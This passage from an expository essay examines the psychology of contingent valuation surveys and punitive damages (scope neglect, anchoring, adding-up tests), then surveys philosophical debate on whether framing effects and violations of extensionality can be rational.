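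- people have well-defined preferences about the damaged resource;
- they choose consistently among hypothetical alternatives to maximise utility;
- neither the accident nor the survey shapes their preferences;
- they would make the same valuations in a real choice.

Kahneman and colleagues reject the assumption that people have well-defined preferences. They think the problem with contingent valuation is an incorrect theory rather than imprecise measurement. They compare pricing the whooping crane to measuring the ether, the substance physicists once thought carried light.

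### Rankings that agree

On their account, a person who states a sum for saving falcons is expressing the same feeling as a person who rates the problem's importance. They write any such response X as

X = A + S + e,

where A is the evaluation shared by all the ways of expressing the attitude, S is specific to the kind of question, and e is error. The idea that one evaluation lies behind many responses goes back to studies from the 1950s, in which people rated all sorts of things, such as wisdom or Paris, on scales like good–bad, kind–cruel and large–small. A single evaluative factor typically accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings.

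If A varies much more than S, different questions should put a list of issues in nearly the same order. Kahneman and Ritov tested this in *Determinants of stated willingness to pay for public goods* (1994), with 37 public issues and 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum. Each issue was a headline with a one-sentence remedy, such as a programme to protect the peregrine falcon from pollution. Each visitor saw 9 to 19 issues and answered only one kind of question about them: how much they would pay, how strongly they supported the remedy, how much satisfaction they would get from contributing, or how important the problem was.

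Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, did much the same with punitive damages. They wrote 28 cases in which a product had injured someone and the company was liable. They gave each of 899 people eligible for jury service ten of the cases. Some participants rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely it deserved punishment, and the rest set punitive damages in dollars.

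In both studies, the researchers took the average answer to each question (the median for damages) and compared the resulting rankings. The last column below shows each correlation divided by the highest value that the reliability of the two measures would allow, as a rough correction for noise.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay and political support, 37 issues | 0.84 | 0.98 |
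| Willingness to pay and expected satisfaction, 37 issues | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Willingness to pay and importance, 37 issues | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Damages and severity of punishment, 28 cases | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Damages and outrage, 28 cases | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The agreement also holds when the descriptions are longer than headlines. Payne and colleagues gave 190 people five contingent valuation surveys of realistic length, on subjects such as wolves, salmon and the air in the Grand Canyon. People stated dollar amounts in one session and gave ratings in another, two weeks apart. The rankings of the five goods by dollar amount and by rating correlated at between 0.67 and 1.

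The specific component S is small but not arbitrary. In further experiments, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein found that people were equally outraged whether the harm was mild or severe, but wanted heavier punishment and higher damages when it was severe. The size of the company affected only the damages. This makes sense, because damages that would ruin a small firm may mean little to a large one.

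High correlations alone do not refute the economists, because people who had preferences about all 37 issues would presumably also rate the issues they would pay most for as the most important. The comparison with jurors is stronger evidence. Jurors are not buying anything, so consumer theory does not apply to them, yet their dollar answers relate to their ratings in the same way as the museum visitors' answers. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, an earlier study of 16 issues, people also offered somewhat more to deal with a threat when humans had caused it than when nature had. This would be odd if they were only buying the result, although someone could have a real preference for undoing human damage.

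### A scale without a common unit

The average dollar answers rank issues well, but individual answers vary enormously. Kahneman and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each kind of answer came from differences between the issues or cases, rather than from differences between people and noise. They did this for the original answers, and again after replacing each person's answers with their ranks.

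| Measure | Share explained, original answers | Share explained, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Political support | 8% | 26% |
| Importance | 16% | 28% |
| Expected satisfaction | 12% | 26% |
| Willingness to pay | 4% | 23% |
| Outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Severity of punishment | 49% | 58% |
| Punitive damages | 6% | 51% |

Their explanation comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. Psychologists often ask people to rate the loudness of tones with numbers. They may first play a standard tone and tell everyone to call it 10, which makes 10 the "modulus". Without a modulus, one person may use numbers around 5 and another around 500, and nobody concludes that the second person hears louder sounds. A survey that asks for dollars also gives no standard case with an agreed price, and it sets no upper limit, so people have to choose their own modulus.

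For example, suppose Hugo would pay $10, $20 and $40 for three programmes, and Iris would pay $100, $200 and $400. They agree on the order and the ratios, but differences between the programmes account for only a quarter of the variation in their six answers. If we replace the dollars with ranks, the programmes account for all of it. Ranks increased the share of variation explained in the real data for the same reason. Taking logarithms also increased it, from 4% to 8% for willingness to pay and from 6% to 42% for punitive damages.

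The dollar award is what matters in court. When Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein formed simulated juries of twelve from their participants' answers, the rankings of the cases by two juries' dollar awards correlated at only about 0.42. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade report in *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law* that judgements of outrage and deserved punishment were fairly uniform across race, age, education, wealth and gender, and became erratic only when people converted them into dollars. Discussion does not seem to help. In a later study by Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, over 500 mock juries deliberated, and their awards were even less predictable than those of individuals.

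Differences like the one between Hugo and Iris might still be meaningful, since Iris may be richer or care more about the environment. If so, high answers should go with high incomes or with other signs of concern, but Kahneman and colleagues report that these correlations are usually low or absent. Desvousges and colleagues describe a more encouraging result. John Loomis asked the same people twice, nine months apart, what they would pay to preserve Mono Lake in California. Their answers correlated at about 0.70, and the sums did not change significantly. This shows that the differences between people last, but they may not be differences in value, since Hugo and Iris would also give stable answers if each kept the same arbitrary modulus.

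Anchoring provides more direct evidence that the amounts are partly arbitrary. Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, asked museum visitors about a programme to save 50,000 seabirds a year from dying in oil spills. Visitors first said whether they would pay a particular amount, then stated the most they would pay. The stated maximum averaged $20.30 among those first asked about $5, and $143.12 among those first asked about $400. Visitors' estimates of the height of California's tallest redwood also varied with the first number they considered, averaging 282 feet after 180 feet and 844 feet after 1,200 feet.

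Although someone might reasonably take $400 as a hint about what the programme costs, anchoring also occurs when the number plainly contains no information. In an experiment by Timothy Wilson and others, people wrote down the last four digits of their social security number and said whether the local phone directory listed more doctors than that number. They then estimated how many doctors it listed, and their estimates were strongly correlated with the digits.

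In many surveys, researchers now ask people whether they would vote for a programme at a stated cost, rather than what sum they would pay. They give different groups different costs and work out the average willingness to pay from the share who say yes at each cost. In *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994), Michael Hanemann defended this referendum format as realistic, since people are used to voting and their answers to similar questions often predict real votes fairly well. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the answers can predict only a referendum with the same wording and context as the survey.

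Yes-or-no answers are also open to anchoring. Across Green and colleagues' questions, an average of 4.3% of people who answered freely gave a number above the highest anchor, but 21.6% of those who were asked about that anchor said it was too low. Average willingness to pay was therefore two to four times as high when calculated from yes-or-no answers as from freely stated sums, depending on the method of calculation. The gap was nearly as large for questions like the one about the redwood's height, where nobody had a reason to be dishonest. This counts against the explanation defenders of referendum questions had given for such gaps, which was that people have more reason to answer a yes-or-no question honestly.

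### Judging a set by a typical member

Even if everyone used dollars in the same way, their answers might depend too little on how much of a good they would get. Desvousges and colleagues tested this in research that Exxon funded after the Alaskan spill. They chose their subject after a newspaper reported that more birds had died in waste-oil ponds in the central United States than in the spill. People read about a plan to make the ponds' owners cover them with wire nets, and stated the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds the plan would save.

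| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's 8.5 million migratory waterfowl, as described | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. The answers varied so much that the $8 difference between the smallest and largest programmes has a margin of error of about $29. The true increase could therefore be as much as $37, or nearly 50%, but that is still very little for a hundred times as many birds.

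The percentages may have contributed to the result. Although 2,000 birds are about 0.02% of the population and 20,000 are about 0.2%, the descriptions of these shares differ only by the word "much". Someone who paid more attention to the percentages than to the numbers of birds would have seen three small problems of about the same size.

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the result to what they call valuation by prototype. Someone who reads about the ponds will probably picture an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, unable to escape. The picture is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying, and the feeling it produces determines the answer. Unless something draws attention to the number, people neglect it, which is called extension neglect.

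The same thing happens with experiences. People who watch an unpleasant film or hold a hand in cold water tend to judge the whole episode by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. The end strongly affects which moment seems typical, so adding a period of milder pain at the end can make an episode seem less bad even though it adds to the total pain.

Other surveys show weak responses to quantity. People in four western states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. In Britain, people would pay 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. Carson and Mitchell, who defend contingent valuation, found a larger response in a study of chlorinated drinking water, where people would pay four times as much ($15.23 against $3.78) to reduce a risk about 600 times as great. If the response was steady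 over that range, each tenfold increase in risk raised willingness to pay by about 65%.

Extension neglect also diminishes when the same people evaluate several quantities, because they can see which are large. Even then, people seem to add the size of the set to their feeling about a typical member, when they should multiply. In unpublished research, Kahneman and Ritov varied the species and the size of its decline, telling people, for example, that the dolphins in a coastal preserve had declined by 50%. Some people rated the importance of the problem, and others said how much of a $40 contribution to an environmental fund they would divert to restoring the species. For both questions, a larger decline raised the answer by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species.

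To see why this is strange, suppose someone values each dolphin at 10 cents and each toad at 2 cents:

| Rule | 100 dolphins | 400 dolphins | 100 toads | 400 toads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | $10 | $40 | $2 | $8 |
| Add | $10 | $16 | $2 | $8 |

Under the multiplying rule, 300 extra dolphins are worth $30 and 300 extra toads are worth $6. Under the adding rule, both are worth $6, even though the person cares five times as much about a dolphin. The pattern in the importance ratings is weaker evidence for adding, because people who multiplied but used a rating scale that compressed high values would look as if they had added, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. This explanation is less plausible for the dollar answers.

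### What a utility function allows

Someone who would pay about $80 to save any number of birds does not violate extensionality, and he may still have a utility function. A function u that rises a lot over the first 2,000 birds and very little over the next 198,000 will reproduce his answers. It even satisfies monotonicity, the usual assumption in economics that more of a good thing is better. The mean did fall by $2 between the first two versions of the bird survey, but this was well within the margin of error.

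Such a utility function would be peculiar. In the bird survey, the first 2,000 birds are worth 4 cents each, while the next 198,000 are each worth about a thousandth as much. That would make sense if people mainly wanted the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. But then their answers would measure the value of contributing, and governments could not use them to estimate the damage from losing another 100,000 birds.

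The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues proposed a stricter test, called the adding-up test. It requires that a person's willingness to pay for two goods together equal their willingness to pay for the first plus their willingness to pay for the second when they already have the first. For example, suppose Jonas would pay $50 to clean the east lake and $60 to clean both the east lake and the west lake. Once he has paid $50 for a clean east lake, he is as well off as he was at the start, so he should be willing to pay up to another $10 for the west lake.

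Suppose he says $45 instead. Then having both lakes clean and being $95 poorer is just as good for him as the original situation. But he has also said the same of having both lakes clean and being $60 poorer. So he would have to be indifferent between losing $95 and losing $60 when both lakes are clean, even though he prefers more money to less. No utility function, however flat or steep, satisfies all of this.

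Economists raise two complications. First, researchers usually tell people that the east lake is already clean without charging them for it, so Jonas has $50 more when he answers the second question than the calculation assumes. This makes little difference. If his income is $50,000 and his willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the extra $50 would raise the consistent answer of $10 by about one cent. Second, the lakes may be substitutes. If Jonas just wants somewhere to swim, he may not care much about a second clean lake. The test already allows for this, because the second question is about the west lake once the east lake is clean. Substitution can explain why he would pay only $60 for both lakes, but not why he would still pay $45 for the second.

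The bird study was therefore not an adding-up test, because Desvousges and colleagues did not ask anyone what they would pay to save more birds once the first 2,000 were safe. If substitution explained the flat answers, people asked that question should have offered very little. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that they would have, because in several studies reminding people of substitutes, or of what they already had, did not change their answers much. They add that if the explanation were right, it would be good news for polluters, since cleaning up a few of Ontario's lakes would satisfy most of the public's demand for clean lakes.

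In one study, people offered $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone. When they first stated a sum for environmental programmes in general and then divided it among narrower causes, the Alaskan coast received an average of $0.29. Substitutes and limited incomes could explain some of the drop, but the first amount was nearly 300 times the second.

### The economists' replies

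Defenders of contingent valuation mostly deny that such results are typical. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Richard Carson argues that these surveys are unlikely to be typically insensitive to scope (the amount of the good). *Contingent Valuation: Controversies and Evidence* concludes that careful design can resolve many of the alleged problems, and that the literature does not generally support the claim that the findings are inconsistent with economic theory.

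Kahneman and colleagues, by contrast, call it naive to expect small changes of method to overcome general laws of psychology. This disagreement is easier to test than the one about whether people have preferences, because if poor questionnaires cause insensitivity to scope, better ones should eliminate it.

Some improved surveys do show sensitivity to scope, but it is not always clear what people were responding to. Carson, Hanemann and others asked about damage from chemicals in the soil of Los Angeles Harbor. People offered more when the damage affected two species of fish and two of birds than when it affected only the fish. Kahneman and colleagues object that the fish were obscure and the birds were bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People may have judged each list by its most valued member, so they might have offered just as much for the birds alone.

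In 1993 a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) panel chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow made sensitivity to scope a requirement. Its report mentioned the bird study, and researchers afterwards had to show that separate samples offered more for a larger programme. Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the bird study, argued in a foreword to the study's 2010 edition that this is more than we ask of shoppers, who can see the alternatives side by side. He noted that researchers increasingly used choice experiments, in which each person compares several levels of a good. These tend to show more sensitivity to scope, but some evidence suggests that they also overstate real payments by more.

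This reply is partly persuasive because joint evaluation helps people judge quantities that mean little to them on their own. But accepting it means accepting part of Kahneman and colleagues' case. If people pay attention to the number of birds only when they see two numbers, the value they put on saving 2,000 birds depends on what else is in the survey, and someone has to decide which comparisons to include.

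Defenders can also point out that hypothetical answers are not wildly different from real payments. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 28 studies that used the same procedure for hypothetical and real payments. According to Boyle, the median overstatement in these studies was only 35%, although many people believe that hypothetical answers are two or three times too high. But this comparison is possible only for things that people can pay for, so the result is weaker evidence about a claim for damage to a distant coast. Real payments may also be insensitive to scope, since a donor who pictures one oil-soaked bird could give $25 in cash however many birds need help.

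### Recent tests of scope and adding-up

A survey can pass the scope test even if the amounts people state differ very little. If about 4,000 people had answered each version of the bird survey, instead of fewer than 300, the difference between $80 and $88 would have been statistically significant. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, reviewed studies that had applied the test and found that all but three, the vast majority, gave no way to tell whether the response to scope was large enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, disputed that paper's conclusions, partly over what the NOAA panel had required.

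Researchers have also looked for patterns across many surveys. *Valuing type and scope of ecosystem conservation* (Hjerpe, Hussain and Phillips, 2015) pooled conservation studies because earlier evidence conflicted on whether people would pay more to conserve more. *Sensitivity to scope of water and wastewater service valuations* (Metcalfe and Sen, 2022) examined surveys by 18 British water companies, which had obtained very different values for the same service improvements despite using notionally similar methods. Customers in different regions may want different things, but the values would also differ if respondents used the dollar or pound scale arbitrarily.

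In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) ran their own adding-up test, and the answers failed it. The economist John Whitehead (2017) argued that they had not followed the economic theory behind the test and that, correctly interpreted, their survey supports contingent valuation. In another comment, he pointed out that they had used a conservative method to calculate average willingness to pay.

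The method matters because yes-or-no answers give little information about people who would pay more than the highest cost in the survey. Suppose 40% of people say yes to paying $100 and 20% say yes to paying $400, which is the highest cost. The most cautious assumption is that nobody would pay more than they have agreed to, which gives an average of 0.4 × $100 + 0.2 × $300 = $100. But if 10% would have said yes to $1,000, the average is at least $60 higher. As Parsons and Myers (2016) point out, estimates depend heavily on how people respond to high costs, yet researchers commonly leave the highest costs out. If more people would pay above the highest cost for the whole programme than for its parts, a cautious method will underestimate the whole by more. The estimates for the parts could then add up to more than the estimate for the whole, even if people's preferences were consistent.

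In 2020 Desvousges, Mathews and Train identified an error in Whitehead's work and claimed to have found eleven more. Whitehead (2024) accepted the first but said that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged, and he described most of the others as fairly standard practice. Both sides are arguing about one set of data, so neither a pass nor a failure would be strong evidence about contingent valuation in general. Better evidence would come from new surveys in which both sides agreed beforehand on the questions and the method of calculation.

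Contingent valuation remains in wide use. The OECD reports that it is still controversial after thousands of studies, and that Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012. In *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (2025), Drupp, Turk and colleagues used contingent valuation studies from around the world to estimate how the value of nature changes with income. This use is less demanding than setting damages in court. If arbitrary moduli are unrelated to income, they add noise to the estimate without biasing it.

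Kahneman and colleagues think governments should take the public's views into account. They suggest that experts and politicians first agree on dollar values for a small set of standard cases of environmental damage, treating public attitudes as one consideration and correcting for things people neglect, such as the extent of the damage. When a real case arose, a survey would ask people to compare its importance with that of the standard cases, and its rank would determine its dollar value. Similarly, jurors could say how severe a punishment should be, and the judge would convert their answer into dollars. Both proposals rely on people's rankings, which the evidence supports better than the dollar amounts they give. But Kahneman and colleagues do not explain how to set the values of the standard cases if the public has no preferences that determine them.

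## Whether valuing one thing differently under two descriptions can be rational

Carla would pay at most $4.00 for a pack of meat labelled 95% fat-free, and at most $3.60 for the same pack labelled 5% fat. According to Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, decision theorists disagree about almost everything, but nearly all of them would call this irrational. Their case against Carla has four premises:

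1. The two labels describe the same outcome.
2. Carla knows that they do.
3. Someone who knows this has no reason to value the outcome differently under the two labels.
4. If she does so anyway, a trader can lead her into a sure loss.

The last two are separate complaints, since Carla might have no reason for her two prices and never lose money because of them, or have a good reason and still lose money. Philosophers and psychologists have disputed all four premises.

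### A trader with two labels

Suppose a trader has a pack with one label on the front and the other on the back. He shows Carla the front, which says 95% fat-free, and sells her the pack for $3.95. Then he turns it over and offers her $3.65 for it. She now thinks it is worth only $3.60, so she sells. She ends up with no meat and 30 cents poorer, and if they repeat this ten times she will have lost $3.00.

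This is a money pump, like the one that exploits the stamp collector with cyclic preferences. But Carla's preferences contain no cycle at any one moment, so the trader has to change the label between trades. For the pump to work:

- he must know roughly what she would pay under each label;
- he must control which label she has in mind when she trades;
- she must act on that label each time without looking ahead;
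- she must be willing to sell for about as much as she would pay.

He does not need to know more about the meat than Carla does. This matters because a trader with better information can take money from anyone, however consistent their preferences are.

People often want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. If Carla wanted 20% more, she would ask $4.32 for the pack with the 5% label showing. The trader could not profit by selling it back to her, since she would never pay that much.

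Carla could also foresee that if she buys the pack she will sell it back and be 30 cents poorer, and so refuse the first trade. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. Or she could buy the pack with a firm plan to keep it and turn down the $3.65 when the trader offers it, which is called resolute choice. Bermúdez objects that resolute choice conflicts with the basic axioms of decision theory, because when the time comes the agent prefers to sell but doesn't.

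Carla can also lose money when she foresees how her valuation will change. Suppose the trader charges $3.85. Carla values the pack at $4.00 while she is looking at the 95% label, so she would gain 15 cents' worth by buying it and keeping it. But she foresees that she will sell it for $3.65 once he turns it over, so she would pay 5 cents for a sticker to cover the other label. Someone who valued the pack at $4.00 under both labels would have no reason to buy the sticker.

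The pump gives Carla a practical reason to settle on one price if she often deals with people who control what she reads. It is weaker evidence that having two prices is irrational in itself, since most shoppers eat the meat they buy rather than trade it again. It hardly applies to decisions that people make once and cannot reverse. The case against Carla therefore depends mainly on whether she could have a good reason for her two prices.

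### What people learn from the choice of words

"5% fat" and "95% fat-free" are logically equivalent descriptions of the meat, but Carla also learns from either label that somebody chose those words, and people do not choose words at random. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that rational choice requires people to treat two wordings alike only if the wordings are "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. They had introduced the idea in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006).

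In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side described the result by how often black came up, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

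If speakers are more likely to use a certain wording when some condition holds, hearing that wording should make a listener more confident that the condition holds. Suppose she thinks the die is equally likely to have one black side or five. If she hears that it came up black three times out of six, the probability that it has one black side rises to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If she hears that it came up white three times out of six, the probability falls to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%, even though the rolls were the same.

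Listeners do seem to pick up such information. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass and an empty one and asked them to pour water from one to the other, then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Questionnaires suggested that participants did not know what the experiment was testing.

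A patient who hears a treatment's mortality rate, and does not know what rate is normal, can reasonably suspect that it is high. Wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks. In one experiment, participants read about either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one with the same success rate, then described the team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to mention its successes rather than its failures if the team was brilliant.

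Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud work this defence into Jeffrey's decision theory, and then into a family of models that do not assume expected utility, so it does not depend on Bayesian decision theory. The defence could justify Carla's prices. Suppose she thinks the meat is either good, and worth $4.20 to her, or poor, and worth $3.40. If the 95% label makes her 75% confident that it is good, the pack is worth 0.75 × $4.20 + 0.25 × $3.40 = $4.00. If the 5% label makes her only 25% confident, it is worth $3.60. The meat has the same amount of fat either way, but "the meat is 5% fat and the shop chose to label it 95% fat-free" is a different proposition from "the meat is 5% fat and the shop chose to label it 5% fat".

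Philosophers of language disagree about whether such information is part of what a sentence means or something listeners work out from its use. If it is part of the meaning, the two labels themselves express different propositions. Either way, Carla has a reason to treat the labels differently.

But this defence may not apply to a shopper. If every shop prints "95% fat-free" because the phrase sells, whatever the quality of its meat, Carla can infer nothing from it. The defence also doesn't excuse her dealings with the trader. By the second round she has seen both labels and knows that he will show whichever suits him, so she learns nothing when he turns the pack over. Even where wording is informative, people might respond to it too strongly, since Sher and McKenzie claim only that the information justifies the direction of the usual effects, not their size.

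A description can also be evidence of what other people will do. Karayer (2024), in *Framing and Rationality*, cites a study by Ross and Ward in which people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. How often they cooperated depended on whether the researchers called it the Wall Street game or the community game. A player who hears "community" might sensibly expect a more cooperative partner. In other games, players need to make the same choice, such as the same number between 0 and 100, without communicating. Michael Bacharach, whose work Grüne-Yanoff reviews, argued that people manage this because they share ways of describing the options, which make some stand out. Someone who ignored how the options were described would coordinate less well.

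### Knowledge that people do not use

Carla knows how to convert one label into the other, but she may not think to do so in the shop. Many participants in framing experiments likewise fail to notice that two descriptions are equivalent, and Bermúdez says that they tend to back down when someone points this out, rather than insist that they may value one thing in two ways.

In *The Logic of Framing Effects* (2023), Francesco Berto and Aybüke Özgün model people like Carla. A standard model treats her beliefs about the two labels as the same belief, because the labels are true in the same possible worlds. Their model also tracks what each belief is about and whether the person has it in working memory or only in long-term memory. Carla can therefore be thinking about fat while her knowledge of how lean the meat is stays in long-term memory. This describes her oversight precisely, but it doesn't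 settle whether she is to blame for it.

Tversky and Kahneman weigh effort against cost, and by that standard Carla is at fault if a second's thought would save her 40 cents. Grüne-Yanoff explains that Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton instead ask how reliably a way of deciding performs in the environment it is meant for. If shops usually put the more flattering label on better meat, Carla's habit of trusting labels could be a good one, even though it serves her badly when she meets the trader.

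### When the agent knows and still cares

The philosopher Frederic Schick argued that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain what people do, because it also matters how they understand their options. One of his examples comes from George Orwell, who went to Spain to fight the Fascists. Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier, but the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and Orwell did not fire. On Schick's view, Orwell was willing to shoot the man under the description "a Fascist" but not under the description "a fellow creature". He knew that both descriptions applied, and he acted on the second because it reflected how he saw the man at the time.

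It is not obvious that the facts stayed the same for Orwell, since a man with both hands on his trousers is also defenceless. Bermúdez offers cases in which the agent learns nothing new. In Aeschylus's play, the Greek fleet cannot sail for Troy unless Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Bermúdez describes his preferences like this:

- Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
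- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, but he values them differently. Bermúdez calls these preferences quasi-cyclical. They would form a cycle if they were about the act however it is described, but Bermúdez thinks that people always choose between outcomes framed in some way. On this view, Agamemnon ranks three items, and his ranking is consistent.

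Bermúdez argues that valuing one thing differently under two descriptions can be rational because people facing a complicated decision ought to be sensitive to all the reasons that bear on it. Standard decision theory starts with a complete list of acts and outcomes, but in real life people have to work out what their options are and what counts for and against them. A reason that is compelling under one description may be easy to miss under another, so they have to look at the decision in more than one way. If they end up with quasi-cyclical preferences, he holds that those preferences are rational because the process that produced them was.

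He applies the same idea to self-control. Suppose Lena is deciding whether to have another drink. She gives the drink a utility of 6 and a clear head tomorrow a utility of 5, so she is about to order. But she gives "having resisted temptation" a utility of 8. If she thinks of going home that way, she can go home and still do what she most prefers, even though she knows that "having resisted temptation" and "a clear head tomorrow" describe the same outcome.

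Thinking about a temptation differently helps people resist it. Mischel and Baker told some children to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds and others to think of them as yummy and chewy. Those thinking of clouds held out for an average of 13 minutes before giving up a larger reward for a smaller one, compared with 5 minutes for the others. But this shows only that a frame can be useful, not that it makes a choice rational. Lena could also think of the drink as celebrating her friend's birthday and give that a utility of 9. The advice to maximise utility doesn't determine which frame she should use, so Bermúdez's account seems to allow either choice.

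### Aspects of an outcome

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. In their view, Agamemnon faces an ordinary trade-off, because he likes one aspect of the sacrifice and hates another. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, similarly suggests that Agamemnon prefers obeying Artemis to failing the fleet only if other things are equal, which they are not, because obeying her means killing his daughter.

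We can see how this works by giving each aspect an invented value and assuming that the values add up:

| Act | Value for the gods and the fleet | Value for his daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice Iphigenia | 8 | −10 | −2 |
| Refuse | −6 | 0 | −6 |

If Agamemnon thinks of the sacrifice only as obedience, it is worth 8, which is better than failing the fleet (−6). If he thinks of it only as murder, it is worth −10, which is worse. These are Bermúdez's quasi-cyclical preferences. But the sacrifice as a whole is worth −2, so Agamemnon should go ahead. If his daughter's death counted for −20 instead of −10, he would have the same quasi-cyclical preferences, but the total would be −12 and he should refuse. The preferences under partial descriptions therefore do not determine what he should do, and he does not need them once he has the totals.

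The same goes for Lena. Bermúdez suggests that she may value having resisted partly as a sign that she will resist in future. If so, the description "a clear head tomorrow" left out something she cares about, and she would value going home, fully described, the same whatever she called it.

Bermúdez would reply that in the hardest cases there are no totals, because the agent cannot combine the frames into a larger one. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, agree that this can happen, but prefer to say that the agent's preferences are incomplete. They mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between looking after his mother and fighting the Nazis. He can rank the options by his duties as a son or by his duties as a citizen, and he may have no principle for reconciling the two rankings. If neither option ranks above the other overall, the wording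 can affect which one he chooses without leading him to choose a worse option.

Preferences can also be incomplete because they are vague. Sher and McKenzie give the example of a mug that someone values at between $5 and $10, with no exact price at which they would be indifferent. Carla may likewise value the pack at somewhere between $3.60 and $4.00. Whether she buys it at $3.80 could then depend on the label without her making a mistake. This seems a better defence of Carla than anything about Agamemnon, and it doesn't require her to infer anything from the label. The trader could still exploit her, though. She may be permitted to buy at $3.95 and to sell at $3.65, but if she does both, she loses 30 cents. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that repeated choices raise further problems.

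Lau also proposes including frames among the objects of choice, which would allow framing effects to be rational without giving up extensionality. Agamemnon would then choose between pairs of an act and a way of seeing it. He can value sacrificing Iphigenia as an act of obedience differently from sacrificing her as an act of murder, because these are different pairs. Extensionality still requires him to give any one pair the same value however we describe it. This is close to Bermúdez's view that people choose between framed outcomes, so he and Lau disagree partly about what to apply the word "extensionality" to.

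The proposal makes most sense when people have some control over how they see things. Lena can decide to treat going home as a victory, and she may enjoy the walk more if she does. Agamemnon has less choice, because the sacrifice is still murder even if he thinks of it as obedience.

Any finer description of outcomes needs a rule for which differences may matter. John Broome proposes that two outcomes count as the same if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. Grüne-Yanoff points out that this rule doesn't help if we want to use extensionality to determine what is irrational.

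### The order in which people consider things

In *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004), Natalie Gold and Christian List ask which requirement of rationality a person has broken when the wording changes their decision. In their model, a person considers propositions one at a time. If what they have already accepted settles whether a proposition is true, they accept that answer. If not, they follow their initial disposition, the judgment they would make if they considered the proposition by itself.

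For example, suppose Karim has to decide whether to report a colleague, who is also his friend, for a mistake that could hurt someone. Reporting him would get him into trouble. Karim is initially disposed to accept all three of these propositions:

- Safety: people should always report mistakes that could hurt someone.
- Loyalty: people should never get their friends into trouble.
- Report: I should report my colleague.

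If someone asks him about "a dangerous mistake", he thinks of Safety first and accepts it. Report follows, so he accepts that too. He then has to reject Loyalty, because he has already decided to get a friend into trouble. But if someone asks him about "getting your friend into trouble", he starts with Loyalty, concludes that he should not report his colleague, and rejects Safety. On Gold and List's account, a framing effect occurs when different presentations lead people to consider things in a different order, and the order changes their decision.

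Karim's initial dispositions are complete, since he is disposed to accept or reject each proposition. They are also consistent in the sense that he is not disposed to accept any proposition together with its negation. But they are not deductively closed, meaning that he is not disposed to accept everything that follows from what he accepts. He is disposed to accept Loyalty but not its implication that he should not report his colleague. If he accepted the implication as well, he would believe both that he should report his colleague and that he shouldn't, so he has to give up or qualify one of his principles.

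Gold and List call such dispositions implicitly inconsistent. Whichever way the conversation goes, Karim never accepts two things that contradict each other, so he may not notice that anything is wrong. The model also covers different ways of asking, since a request for a price may make someone think of money first.

Deductive closure is a very demanding condition, which even the mathematician who priced tickets on Fermat's Last Theorem violated. So although Gold and List identify what goes wrong in this kind of framing effect, whether the person is to blame still depends on how hard the logical consequences were to see.

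Some changes of preference may involve no failure of logic. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) proposes a model in which people's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate them at the time. Karim might have no principle about loyalty but care more about his friend when someone mentions him.

### Which framing effects are mistakes

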